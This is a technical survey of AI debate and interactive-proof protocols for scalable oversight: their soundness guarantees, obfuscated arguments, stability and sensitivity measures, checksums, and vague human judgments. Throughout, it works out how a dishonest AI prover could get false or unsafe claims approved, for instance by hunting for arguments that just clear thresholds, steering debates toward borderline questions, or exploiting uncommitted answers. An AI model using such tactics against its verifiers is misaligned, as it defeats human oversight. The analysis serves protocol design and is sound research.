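The theorem doesn't cover scores between 1/3 and 2/3, but its proof implies bounds for them. If the procedure says yes with probability p, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept with probability at least about 0.96p − 0.01, and an honest opponent can hold that probability to at most about 0.96p + 0.07. The debate therefore roughly reproduces the procedure's split.

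At p = 0.6, the honest prover wins at least 57 percent of debates, and a majority vote over many debates makes acceptance almost certain. The prover doesn't have to lie to achieve this, and an honest opponent can't prevent it. A prover who wants approval can look for instances that the procedure would approve in slightly more than half of its runs.

### When the prover supplies the argument

In a second version of the protocol, the prover supplies part of what the procedure examines. The researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and the prover writes a plan for the review and justifies each step. The procedure then checks that every step of the plan is clearly correct and carries out the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the same completeness, soundness and query complexity for this version.

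The theorem relies on a much stronger promise, however. For a true claim, at least one argument must lead the procedure to say yes with probability above 2/3. For a false claim, every argument up to a certain length, including the most misleading one, must lead it to say yes with probability below 1/3.

Testing a sample of arguments can't establish this. If one in 10,000 arguments for a false claim has a probability of 0.6, someone who tests 100 random arguments has a 99 percent chance of finding no such argument, but a prover that tries 100,000 will find about ten. The prover can then submit the best one and forecast the raters' split correctly at every step. An honest opponent has no wrong forecast to object to, and the verifier accepts at least 57 percent of the time.

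The steps of the soundness proof are still valid, but the proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that no argument for a false claim reaches 1/3, and the prover has found one that does. Giving the opponent more computing power wouldn't help, and asking more raters would only confirm that the prover predicted their split correctly. This analysis doesn't appear in the 2023 paper, but it follows from the paper's definitions.

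An argument that scores above 2/3 causes a different problem. The formal definition counts a claim as true if such an argument exists, so accepting the claim is correct by that definition, even if the claim is actually false. The guarantee covers only what the raters would conclude, and if a false claim has such an argument, the procedure was a poor test of truth from the start.

Provers may find such arguments even if nobody tells them to deceive. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that optimization pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Training a prover to win debates applies this kind of pressure. Their argument is about AI systems that do safety research, and it doesn't measure how often debaters would mislead raters.

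A designer can make misleading arguments less successful by changing the procedure. The opponent in this protocol can only challenge forecasts, not persuade the raters. Irving (2025) points out in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that counterarguments and judge training are part of the procedure's design, not part of the protocol that checks it. For example, raters could read the best objection to each step before they judge it. The designer could then train provers to argue for claims already known to be false and record the highest score they reach. A score above 1/3 would show that the promise fails, but a low score would show only that these provers hadn't found a better argument.

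### Judges who are wrong together

Asking more raters averages out random variation, but not errors that most of them share. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can cause such systematic errors when people oversee AI models more capable than themselves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues end by asking whether debate could still work if human judgment were wrong on some questions, either an arbitrary set of limited size or a random set. They also ask whether one could separate real randomness in judgments from the verifier's ignorance of the truth.

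Irving has since proposed a partial answer. It assumes that raters are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. The opponent may mark up to a fraction ε of questions as unreliable and replace the raters' answers to them with any others. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover can win exactly when some argument survives every such set of errors. Irving doesn't know how much of this holds for debaters with realistic limits.

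Irving raises the further difficulty that ε could be a share of the questions people normally answer or of those that come up in debates. Debaters might steer toward strange questions that make up less than a share ε of the questions people normally answer, and raters could be wrong about all of them. The owner in the audit could get around a measured disagreement rate in much the same way, by training a model to divide the raters.

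In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known right answer. Dai also worried that the opponent could use its whole allowance on the questions that matter. If ε is 1 percent and there are a million equally likely questions, the opponent may replace 10,000 answers, which could include all 1,000 that an honest prover's argument depends on. Irving replied that larger teams of experts can sometimes provide better answers for comparison, and that otherwise one could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this second method sets ε based on competitiveness rather than safety.

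The question remains open in later work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a verifier needs to read only about 20 bits to settle a debate about a million-bit input, but leaves open how questions about human values would change that number. The July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, whose protocol requires stable arguments, still lists systematic human error as a problem for future work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) returns to a fixed yes-or-no answer for each question and defines the truth of the simplest claims by that answer, so judges in its model can't be wrong about them.

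## Debate that rejects delicate arguments

Doubly-efficient debate requires the prover to write out every step of a procedure, although the verifier examines at most one. Two later protocols avoid this by splitting a claim into subclaims, choosing one, and repeating this until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to answer. The debaters follow only one path through the argument and don't write out the rest.

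Another difference from doubly-efficient debate is that the promise concerns the argument rather than the procedure. Instead of requiring the procedure to clearly favor one answer on every instance, these protocols require the argument to be stable, meaning that its conclusion survives small errors in its supporting claims. Only completeness depends on this promise, because a false claim should fail whether or not the argument for it is stable.

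### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the simplest recursive debate, the prover splits a claim into subclaims and the opponent picks the one that looks false. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe human debates of this kind, many about physics problems. They report that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent had no way to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

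The standard example uses a number N that is the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long. A fast test shows both debaters that N is not prime, but neither can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest prover claims that N is prime. It divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Nine of these subclaims are true. The opponent can't tell which one is false without factoring N, so it can only guess, and the prover then divides the chosen range into ten again. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about 300 rounds, and a guessing opponent has practically no chance of choosing the range that contains the factor every time.

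Telling judges to distrust long arguments in which nobody can point to an error could also lead them to distrust honest arguments. Almost every step of an obfuscated argument is correct, so checking steps may not distinguish it from an honest one, in which every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano also describe a general way to build obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise, then argues that the answer follows from it. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

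### Asking for probabilities instead of objections

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, no longer asks the second debater to find the flaw. This debater, the estimator, only states probabilities, and the prover has to show where they are wrong:

1. The prover answers the original question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is "yes".
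2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator states a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether earlier subclaims are true.
4. The protocol draws a truth value for each subclaim from these probabilities and works out what the values imply for the claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
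5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters return to step 2.

After d rounds of splitting, the judgment oracle answers the remaining question, and the prover gains or loses by the same rule. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives a small initial reward, which is larger when the estimator agrees more with the prover's answer.

In the factoring example, the estimator is confident that N is not prime, so the prover's initial reward is close to zero. The estimator can then assign equal probability to each of the ten ranges, exactly one of which contains the factor, so each subclaim is 90 percent likely to be true. If the prover picks a range and says that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. The prover can't profit from the flaw hidden in its argument because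 it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

### What stability requires

Now suppose the prover is honest and the estimator is not. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the probability of every subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most

ρ · ε.

Suppose a true claim has an argument that is 4-stable at every level, and the debate splits the claim over three rounds. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 60 percent, so its error is 0.4. Its probabilities for the subclaims must either conflict with the 60 percent, which lets the prover collect a reward at once, or include at least one error of 0.1 or more. The prover picks the subclaim with the largest error. If the estimator remains consistent, the error is at least 0.025 after the second round and 0.00625 after the third, when the judgment oracle reveals it.

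These errors shrink by a factor of four each round, so the protocol multiplies the reward weights by four each round, from 1/64 in the first round to 1 in the last. According to the published proof, the prover collects at least 0.4/64, or about 0.0063, no matter when the estimator stops lying. The lie reduces the prover's initial reward by only 0.4/256, or about 0.0016, so the estimator does better by telling the truth.

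The calculation fails for an argument that needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true. Even if they all are, the estimator can assign probability 1 to exactly one being false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Its probability for each subclaim is then off by only 0.01, but it is completely wrong about the conclusion.

The July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability. The first version limited the error in each subclaim's conditional probability, given the truth values of the earlier subclaims. The revision limits the error in each subclaim's marginal (overall) probability. An example that is not from the paper shows why this matters. Suppose 99 true subclaims decide a claim by majority vote. If the estimator gives each subclaim at least a 90 percent chance of being true, whatever the truth values of the earlier ones, then its probabilities imply that a majority is almost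 certain to be true. Errors of this kind are smaller in the main claim than in the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) had such cases in mind when they wrote in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that 90 percent belief in each subclaim should lead to, say, 95 percent belief in the main claim.

But the estimator can also make its errors coincide by assigning a 19.8 percent probability to a random group of 50 subclaims failing together. Each subclaim is still 90 percent likely to be true, but the majority fails almost 20 percent of the time. Under the corrected definition, this argument has ρ of about 2, and no argument whose conclusion can change has ρ below 1. Errors can therefore grow at every level, and the gap in rewards between honest and dishonest provers shrinks in proportion to 1/ρ^d.

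### Why lying doesn't pay on average

The estimator usually can't tell which subclaims are true. To win against a dishonest prover, it only needs estimates that this prover can't distinguish from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such estimates exist by describing a way to construct them:

1. Start by treating every combination of answers to the q subclaims as equally likely.
2. Look for a test, built from a few uses of the prover's own strategy, that tells the estimates from the truth by more than a small margin δ on average.
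3. If there is one, adjust the estimates to reduce the difference, and return to step 2.

A standard result about gradient descent limits the number of adjustments to order 2^q/δ². Nobody could carry out this construction, because step 2 requires the true answers, but it proves that a winning estimator of limited size exists. The proof doesn't use stability, so even if a dishonest prover offers an unstable argument full of intractable subclaims, some estimator with comparable resources keeps the prover's expected reward low.

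What counts as "comparable" depends heavily on the number of subclaims, q. In the revised proof, the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims and a 90-digit number for 99 subclaims. The protocol therefore suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

The guarantee is also an average over questions. A prover that answers 90 percent of questions correctly can earn at most about 90 percent of an honest prover's reward, plus a small margin. This gives the prover a reason to answer correctly during training, but it doesn't ensure a correct answer to any particular question, and an estimator may be reliably wrong about some rare kind of question. This suggests that a prover that can choose which questions come up can choose that kind, as with any average error rate.

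The existence proof doesn't show that training will find good estimators. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained both debaters on reading-comprehension questions, and the debaters drifted into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. But they started from a one-billion-parameter model and trained the estimator for calibration instead of on the protocol's own reward, so the experiment is weak evidence about how larger models would behave.

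### Measuring delicacy with majority votes

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that covers the same class of stable arguments and gives a guarantee for each individual question. It relies on fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily a few hidden errors could overturn a conclusion. The revised prover-estimator paper proves that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

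Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers support it, and a prover says that 66 do. A majority is 50, so if the assumption is not justified, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random finds one that doesn't with probability at least 17/66, or about 26 percent. The fractional block sensitivity is the inverse, 66/17, or about 4. If the prover instead says that 50 papers support the assumption, being wrong about one of them is enough to overturn the conclusion, and the sensitivity is 50.

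| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest that must be false if the claim is | Sensitivity | Chance that one check finds a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51 percent |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39 percent |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26 percent |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11 percent |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2 percent |

The general definition works for any rule that combines subclaims into a conclusion. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing the prover's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Give each subclaim i a weight t_i of at least 0, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight,

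t_1 + t_2 + … + t_q.

Every group of 17 of the 66 papers is a sensitive block, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total weight is 66/17.

The weights also determine where to look for errors, because the opponent checks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. Suppose the assumption also requires that a certain dataset is genuine. This subclaim is a sensitive block by itself and so needs a weight of 1, which raises the total to about 4.9. The opponent should then check the dataset about 20 percent of the time and each paper about 1 percent of the time. (The robustness condition in the single-prover proofs of Chen, Kalai and Xi corresponds to the special case of equal weights.)

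### A debate that checks for delicacy

Everyone agrees in advance on the rule for combining subclaims, the number of levels d and the highest permissible sensitivity ρ. The prover answers the original question, and each level then runs as follows:

1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims and gives a yes-or-no answer to each. If these answers don't imply the prover's answer to the current claim, the prover loses.
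2. The opponent calculates the sensitivity of the argument at those answers. If it exceeds ρ, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using the weights, and the prover has to defend its answer to that one at the next level.

After d levels, the judgment oracle answers the one remaining question. The prover wins if its answer agrees.

An honest prover wins every time, provided that it knows an argument with sensitivity at most ρ at each step and can answer every subclaim in it. For a prover whose original answer is wrong, Li and colleagues prove that

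P(prover loses) ≥ ρ^(−d).

Call the subclaims that the prover answered wrongly B.

1. B can't be empty. If every answer were right, they would imply the right answer to the current claim, but step 1 of the protocol forces them to imply the prover's wrong one.
2. Reversing the answers in B makes them all correct, which reverses the conclusion. So B is a sensitive block, and its weights add up to at least 1.
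3. The total weight is at most ρ, or the prover would already have lost. The opponent therefore picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/ρ.
4. The prover is now defending another wrong answer, so the same reasoning applies one level down. After d levels, the prover has either lost already or is defending a wrong answer to a basic question with probability at least ρ^(−d), and the oracle exposes it.

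The opponent never needs to know which answers are wrong. It only has to understand how the conclusion depends on them.

With 99 subclaims per split, three levels and ρ = 4, the argument has 99³ = 970,299 basic questions, but ρ^d is only 64. A single debate therefore has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Because an honest prover never loses, the verifier can repeat the debate and reject after any loss. After 293 debates, a false claim has less than a 1 percent chance of going undetected, and a person has answered 293 questions instead of 970,299. If the designer allowed arguments as delicate as the vote of 50 out of 99, ρ^d would be 125,000 and the same confidence would take about 576,000 debates.

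This approach gives worst-case soundness rather than the average-case soundness of prover-estimator debate. The bound holds for each false claim separately, so a prover gains nothing by choosing which questions to debate. The opponent also has one fixed strategy that works against every prover, whereas a winning estimator must adapt to the prover it faces. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable but have not tested it.

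### How many questions any checker needs

No other protocol can do much better on the same arguments if it treats human judgment as a black box. Suppose every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every basic question is different. Li and colleagues prove that a checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the oracle's answers are, must ask at least

(1 − 2ε) · ρ^d

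questions. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and an error rate of 1 percent, this comes to 63 questions, while the protocol uses 293. The bound holds even for a checker who sees the whole argument and has an honest opponent's help.

The vote of 66 out of 99 illustrates the proof's idea. No matter how a checker divides its questions among the 66 papers, some group of 17 papers receives at most 17/66 of the questions. If exactly those 17 papers do not support the claim, the conclusion is false, and the checker can detect this only if it asked about one of them. These fractions multiply when there are several levels.

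### Which true claims fail

In the language of promise problems, which neither paper uses for this purpose, the conditions are as follows.

| Claim | Arguments that the prover knows | Required verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True | at least one stable argument whose subclaims it can answer | accept |
| True | no such argument | none |
| False | any | reject |

The borderline region therefore contains only true claims. For the fever answers, a dishonest prover did best by submitting the worst answer that might pass. Here, the most it can gain from that region is approval of a true claim. Under Li and colleagues' protocol it can't gain even that, because the opponent rejects any overly delicate argument at the first check.

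Rejecting delicate arguments may make it much harder for honest provers to defend safety claims. Suppose a plan is safe only if each of its 99 steps is. If the prover lists all the steps at once, the sensitivity is 99. The prover could group them four at a time to keep ρ at 4, but three levels of grouping can hold only 64 steps, and for those ρ^d and q^d are both 64, so the debate saves nothing over asking about every step. It is much easier to defend the claim that the plan is unsafe. A prover who says that step 17 is dangerous has an argument with a sensitivity of 1, and the opponent can go straight to that step. This asymmetry between establishing danger and establishing safety in these protocols follows from the definitions, though neither paper discusses it.

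Beth Barnes, commenting on the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, was impressed by the mathematics but doubted that it should change anyone's mind about obfuscated arguments. Any debate becomes sound if it ignores every argument that might be obfuscated, and Barnes had thought from the start that the difficulty was telling honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones. Barnes doesn't think the protocol solves the examples in the original post. Barnes also read the 2025 definition of stability as ruling out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step. The corrected definition is less strict, because it lets errors grow by up to a factor of ρ at each level. Short arguments that need every step can therefore qualify, but for long ones, such as the 99-step plan, the debate saves little or nothing.

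Brown-Cohen and colleagues largely accept this limit, acknowledging that some questions will be out of reach even when both debaters know the answer. They hope that precise and fuzzy claims can be handled separately, with computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for those that rest on noisy evidence. They also argue that a fuzzy argument shouldn't depend on any single piece of evidence, and point out that scientists who pool many studies routinely check whether dropping one would change the result. How much this division would help depends on how many important claims are both fuzzy and delicate, as "every step of this plan is acceptable" seems to be, and nobody has measured that number.

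### Borderline basic questions

Both protocols assume that the judgment oracle has a fixed yes-or-no answer to every basic question, whereas the 2023 debate modeled judgment as a share of raters. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct, which settles borderline basic questions by assumption. The paper's own model, in which a person checks a single AI, excludes such questions because it leaves out statements with no definite truth value.

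Neither debate paper discusses whether a prover could steer a debate toward such questions, so what follows is inference. The prover has the means in both protocols because it writes the subclaims. In prover-estimator debate it also chooses which subclaim to pursue, while in the 2026 protocol the opponent picks one of the prover's subclaims at random.

Suppose that 46 of the 99 papers clearly support a claim, 33 clearly don't, and 20 are borderline. If the oracle counts the borderline papers as support, the total is 66, the sensitivity is about 4, and the claim passes. If it counts them as opposed, the total is 46 and the claim is false. The delicacy check doesn't detect this because it measures how many answers would have to change, not whether the 20 borderline ones might all change together. A prover that knows how the oracle treats borderline cases can therefore win without giving any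 answer that is wrong under the model. It can do this by phrasing its subclaims loosely, for example by asking whether a paper is "broadly reassuring" instead of whether it reports fewer than a certain number of injuries.

Li and colleagues give the judge some protection by letting the combining rule reject any split that isn't obviously valid. But a valid split can still consist of vague questions. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) make the related point that debaters in the 2023 debate can choose which true claims to present and how to frame them, even when the verdict is correct.

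Without the assumption of fixed answers, an honest prover can lose by chance. If a random rater answers the final question and raters split evenly on the 20 borderline papers, an honest prover who counts those papers as support loses about 15 percent of one-level debates. The verifier needs 16 such debates to catch a false claim 99 percent of the time, and the honest prover would win all 16 only about 7 percent of the time.

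A safer rule would let the judge answer "unclear" and count that as a loss for the prover. If the prover's original answer is wrong under some way of settling the borderline questions, and the combining rule remains valid under that settlement, then the proof by Li and colleagues shows that the debate ends with probability at least ρ^(−d) on a question where the prover's answer conflicts with the settlement. The prover loses there, because the question is either borderline or clear and answered wrongly. Only claims that are true under every settlement can then pass reliably, which is also Fine's condition for a vague sentence to be true. An honest prover with 70 clearly supportive papers still wins, because it can count all the doubtful ones as opposed, and the opponent then checks only the 70.

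This is the "must reject" rule applied to basic questions, and it has the same difficulty. Judges would have to separate clear cases from unclear ones, and that boundary is no sharper than the original. If they mistake a borderline question for a clear one, the prover can exploit the mistake.

A designer can at least check whether steering occurs. Irving points out that one can always see from trained debaters' behavior which questions reach the human judge. If panels of raters split on those questions much more often than on ordinary ones, the debaters are probably steering toward borderline questions. Charlie Steiner raised a similar worry about prover-estimator debate, asking what happens if people are consistently biased and the prover both writes and picks the subclaims. Irving replied that such a bias can make even the full computation unsafe, before a protocol takes any shortcuts.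 The same applies to borderline questions, since a person who answered all 970,299 questions would still have to settle the vague ones somehow.

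## A single-prover proof and the danger of nearby inputs

Every form of debate gives the verifier a second AI model that opposes the prover. Chen and colleagues doubt that two models will have equal abilities, or that one of them will reliably argue for the truth. In July 2026, they showed how to use a single untrusted prover instead. In their protocols, the verifier puts only a few questions to the judgment oracle, but it can check only a restricted set of procedures.

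### Why one wrong answer is enough

Some restriction is unavoidable because Barbara and colleagues proved that no proof system saves many oracle queries in general. A simplified version of their argument uses a procedure that makes 1,000 yes-or-no queries with random answers and accepts if the number of "yes" answers is odd. Suppose an honest prover can get true claims accepted at least two times in three, and the verifier makes only 100 of the queries.

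Suppose the number is even, so the claim is false. A dishonest prover picks one question at random, pretends its answer is the opposite, and otherwise acts as an honest prover would. With the pretended answer the number is odd, so the prover's messages would convince a verifier who never asks that question. The verifier asks it with probability at most 1/10, so it accepts the false claim with probability at least 2/3 − 1/10, or about 57 percent. To reduce this probability to 1/3, the verifier would have to ask at least a third of the questions.

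This prover can keep up the pretense for any number of rounds with hardly more computation than an honest prover needs, so the theorem also covers long conversations and provers with limited computing power.

### Robust procedures

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by covering only robust procedures. A procedure is ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If a changed answer leads to different later questions, their new answers don't count as further changes. When a claim about such a procedure is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong in any list that would make the procedure accept. If ε is 1 percent and the list can't change, 459 random checks find a wrong answer with 99 percent probability.

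Robustness is a promise, and the papers on this approach differ on which inputs must satisfy it. Chen and colleagues require it for every possible input. A majority vote among 1,000 raters fails if even one input divides them 501 to 499, and the theorem then doesn't apply to the procedure at all. Guan and colleagues require robustness only for the input under review. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, require it only if the claim is false, because an honest prover can always prove a true one.

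In this last version, the borderline region contains only claims that are barely false, whereas in debates over stable arguments it contained only true claims. A dishonest prover can therefore get a false claim approved. For example, if approval requires 500 "yes" answers out of 1,000 and an instance has 499, the prover can change one answer, and a check of one randomly chosen answer will miss the change 999 times in 1,000.

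A designer can move the borderline region by requiring a proof of more than the real standard. If the real standard is 50 percent, the verifier can demand a proof that at least 60 percent of the answers are "yes". For any instance below 50 percent, that claim is false by more than 10 percent of the answers, so the guarantee applies. The verifier may still accept false claims about instances between 50 and 60 percent, but those instances meet the real standard. This remedy follows from the definitions, though none of these papers proposes it.

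### When the questions are fixed in advance

The main tool of Chen and colleagues is the proof of proximity from the audit of harmlessness rates. The verifier in such a proof reads a few entries of a long input and has to reject only inputs that are far from valid. Here the long input is the list of all the procedure's questions and the oracle's answers. The verifier has no reliable copy of this list and must ask the prover for each entry it reads.

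If no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol is as follows:

1. The prover and verifier run a proof of proximity to show that the list makes the procedure accept. At the end, the verifier names the entries it wants to read.
2. The prover sends those entries. The verifier puts each question to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.
3. An ordinary interactive proof shows that these are the questions the procedure really asks. This proof doesn't involve the oracle, because the questions depend only on the instance.

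Steps 2 and 3 force the prover to send the true entries, so the proof of proximity works as if the verifier were reading the true list. If the claim is false, robustness ensures that this list is far from any list that would lead to acceptance, and the verifier will probably reject.

### Two proofs that fail together

Step 3 no longer works if some questions depend on earlier answers, because checking a question then involves the oracle too. Chen and colleagues explain why the obvious solution, a second proof of proximity for the earlier answers, fails. A small example (not theirs) shows how it fails.

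An AI system has written an eight-section guide to treating fevers. Doctors could follow all of the sections safely, but parents could not. The procedure has two questions for each section. The first is "Is this meant for doctors?" If the answer is yes, the second is "Is it safe for doctors?" Otherwise, the second is "Is it safe for parents?" The procedure approves the guide if the second answer is "yes" for at least five sections.

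In fact the whole guide is meant for parents. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the true answers are 00000000 at both levels. The verdict is robust because changing one answer at either level adds at most one "yes" at the second level, so approval would take at least 5 changes among the 16 answers.

Suppose the second proof tolerates one wrong bit in the first-level answers. A dishonest prover can then proceed as follows:

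1. It claims that the second-level answers are 11111111. In the first proof, the verifier asks to read the third entry.
2. The prover sends the question "Is section 3 safe for doctors?" with the answer "yes". The oracle confirms the answer.
3. The second proof has to show that this was the right question to ask. The true string 00000000 leads to the question about parents, but 00100000 leads to the one about doctors and differs from the truth in only one bit. The second proof therefore doesn't have to reject.

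If the verifier had asked for the sixth entry, the prover would have relied on 00000100 instead. Each possible reply is justified by some nearby string, but no nearby string justifies more than one reply. So the verifier may approve a guide that should have failed by a wide margin.

Neither proof's guarantee has been violated. The second proof guarantees only that some string close to the true one fits the prover's replies, and nine strings are close enough. The first proof's guarantee holds only if its input was fixed before the verifier chose what to read, and here the prover chose the input afterward.

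Reading more entries doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 sections and a tolerance of 5 percent, the prover can change 50 first-level answers, which is enough to justify its replies to a verifier who reads 20 entries. The number of entries the verifier reads depends on ε, not on the length of the list, so a longer list lets the prover change more answers for each entry the verifier reads.

In this example, the final verdict is robust but the intermediate step is not, because changing one answer at the first level replaces a whole question at the second. Goldwasser and Kalai likewise point out that the earlier stages of a long computation may not be robust even when its final output is.

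### Committing to the answers with a checksum

Chen and colleagues repair the protocol by making the prover commit to its answers before either proof begins. For the list at each level, the prover sends a checksum, which is a short string computed from the list. Each proof must also show that the lists it uses match their checksums. By design, two different strings that are both close to a third never have the same checksum, so at most one string near the true one can match.

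For the eight-bit example, the sum of the positions of the 1s is a suitable checksum. It is 0 for 00000000, 3 for 00100000 and 6 for 00000100. Whatever the true string is, the nine strings within one bit of it have different sums, because changing the bit in position j raises or lowers the sum by j.

The prover now has to send a number before it knows which entry the verifier will read. If it sends 3, it can justify the question about doctors only for section 3. A verifier who reads one random entry will choose a different section seven times in eight, and the prover will then probably fail one of the two proofs.

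The verifier doesn't compute the checksums, which would require all the answers. The prover can still commit to a slightly wrong string, but robustness makes that harmless. The argument proceeds level by level:

1. The first-level questions depend only on the instance, so they are fixed.
2. The checksum leaves at most one string of first-level answers near the true one. That string fixes the second-level questions.
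3. The same reasoning applies at each later level. With d levels, each has an error allowance of ε/d, so the total stays within ε and the procedure's output is still correct.

The next table lists the resources required, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The procedure uses ℓ questions in d levels, its longest chain of steps has length D, and the instance has length n. In the first two rows, a false claim passes with probability at most 2^−σ. In the last row, the bound is 1/2 and holds only for provers with realistic computing power.

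| Protocol | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's running time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| Questions depend on earlier answers | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| The same, with cryptography | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | constant |

Suppose a procedure has a million questions and ε is 1 percent. Setting σ = 7 keeps the error below 1 percent. By these formulas, the verifier asks about 700 questions if they are all fixed in advance and about 2,100 if there are three levels. The verifier's computer does more work, partly because a checksum must be long enough to separate strings with up to εℓ errors, or 10,000 here. This is a good exchange when human judgments cost much more than computation.

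The cryptographic version replaces the checksums with a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole list. Nobody can feasibly find two lists with the same fingerprint, so the prover can't switch between them. The verifier then checks 2/ε random entries. If more than a fraction ε of the prover's answers are wrong, the prover goes undetected with probability at most about 14 percent.

Guan and colleagues get the same effect without cryptography by rewinding the prover, an AI model. The verifier saves the model's state after the model computes its list, then restores that state before asking for each entry. The model's reply then can't depend on which other entries the verifier has read. This fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

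All these methods also require the verifier's choices to be unpredictable. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that robustness isn't enough if the public parameters are short and a fixed public rule selects only a small share of the answers to check. Their counterexample is a majority vote. After seeing the parameters, a dishonest prover chooses an instance for which the checked answers are "yes" and nearly all the others are "no".

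### Commitments for vague words

A proof of proximity is a gap guarantee whose borderline region consists of strings that are close to a valid string but not valid themselves. The failed construction shows that two such guarantees can each hold while their combination fails, if between the two stages a dishonest party can choose a string from the borderline region. Chen and colleagues discuss this only for strings, but the same can happen with vague words.

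Suppose a company wants approval for a chatbot that gives medical advice. One committee approves it on condition that a "qualified person" reviews doubtful answers, and a second committee checks that this happens. Doctors are clearly qualified and people without training clearly aren't, while first-aid volunteers are borderline, so either accepting or refusing them is permissible. The first committee had doctors in mind and would have refused volunteers, but the second accepts them. Both committees are right about every clear case, but the company ends up with an arrangement the first would have rejected.

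The committees can prevent this by requiring the company to list the reviewers' job titles before the first meeting. Like a checksum, the list ensures that both stages judge the same thing. This works here because the company will employ only a few kinds of reviewer.

How much a verifier must commit to depends on the structure of the borderline region. For the 49 borderline fever answers, a monotone verifier can commit to a single number, the score at which it starts to accept. If nobody could rank those answers, it would need to commit to 49 separate verdicts. People may have to apply a phrase such as "broadly safe" to texts that nobody has written yet, so no list of verdicts is long enough. A designer could publish verdicts on 50 test cases, but many readings of the phrase would agree on those cases and disagree on others, and a prover can look for a case where they disagree.

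Checksums also rely on the oracle always giving the same answer to the same question. They can keep the raters' recorded answers from changing, but not the raters' interpretation of the question. If a panel reads "safe" strictly at one stage and loosely at the next, the prover can exploit the change without altering any recorded answers. Using the same recorded answers at every stage, or an AI judge that isn't retrained between stages, would remove this inconsistency, though the shared reading could still be a poor one.

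Signatures have the same limit. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes that the oracle sign each answer cryptographically. A physician, for example, would sign every medical judgment. A prover can't forge a signed answer, so the verifier doesn't need an honest opponent or a robust procedure. But a signature on "yes, this is broadly safe" proves only that the physician gave that answer.

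Signing also saves less human work. An AI model that has learned to predict raters' answers could act as the prover in Chen and colleagues' method, but it can't predict the raters' signatures, so people would have to answer every question in the procedure. Signatures therefore suit databases and laboratory instruments better than human judgment.

### Should human judgment be used only in robust procedures?

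Chen and colleagues defend robustness much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues defended the Lipschitz condition. They argue that a verdict wouldn't mean much if a few human mistakes could reverse it. This argument is persuasive for questions such as whether most studies support a treatment, where many answers contribute and no single one should decide the verdict.

This argument is less persuasive for the legal contract, which is also Chen and colleagues' opening example, because every passage of a contract has to be correct. If one passage in 1,000 is bad, one false answer is enough to get the contract approved, and finding that answer is as hard as finding the one violated clause in a formula of 1,000 clauses. The verdict "this contract is unacceptable because of passage 417" depends on a single judgment, but it is still meaningful, and several lawyers can examine that passage.

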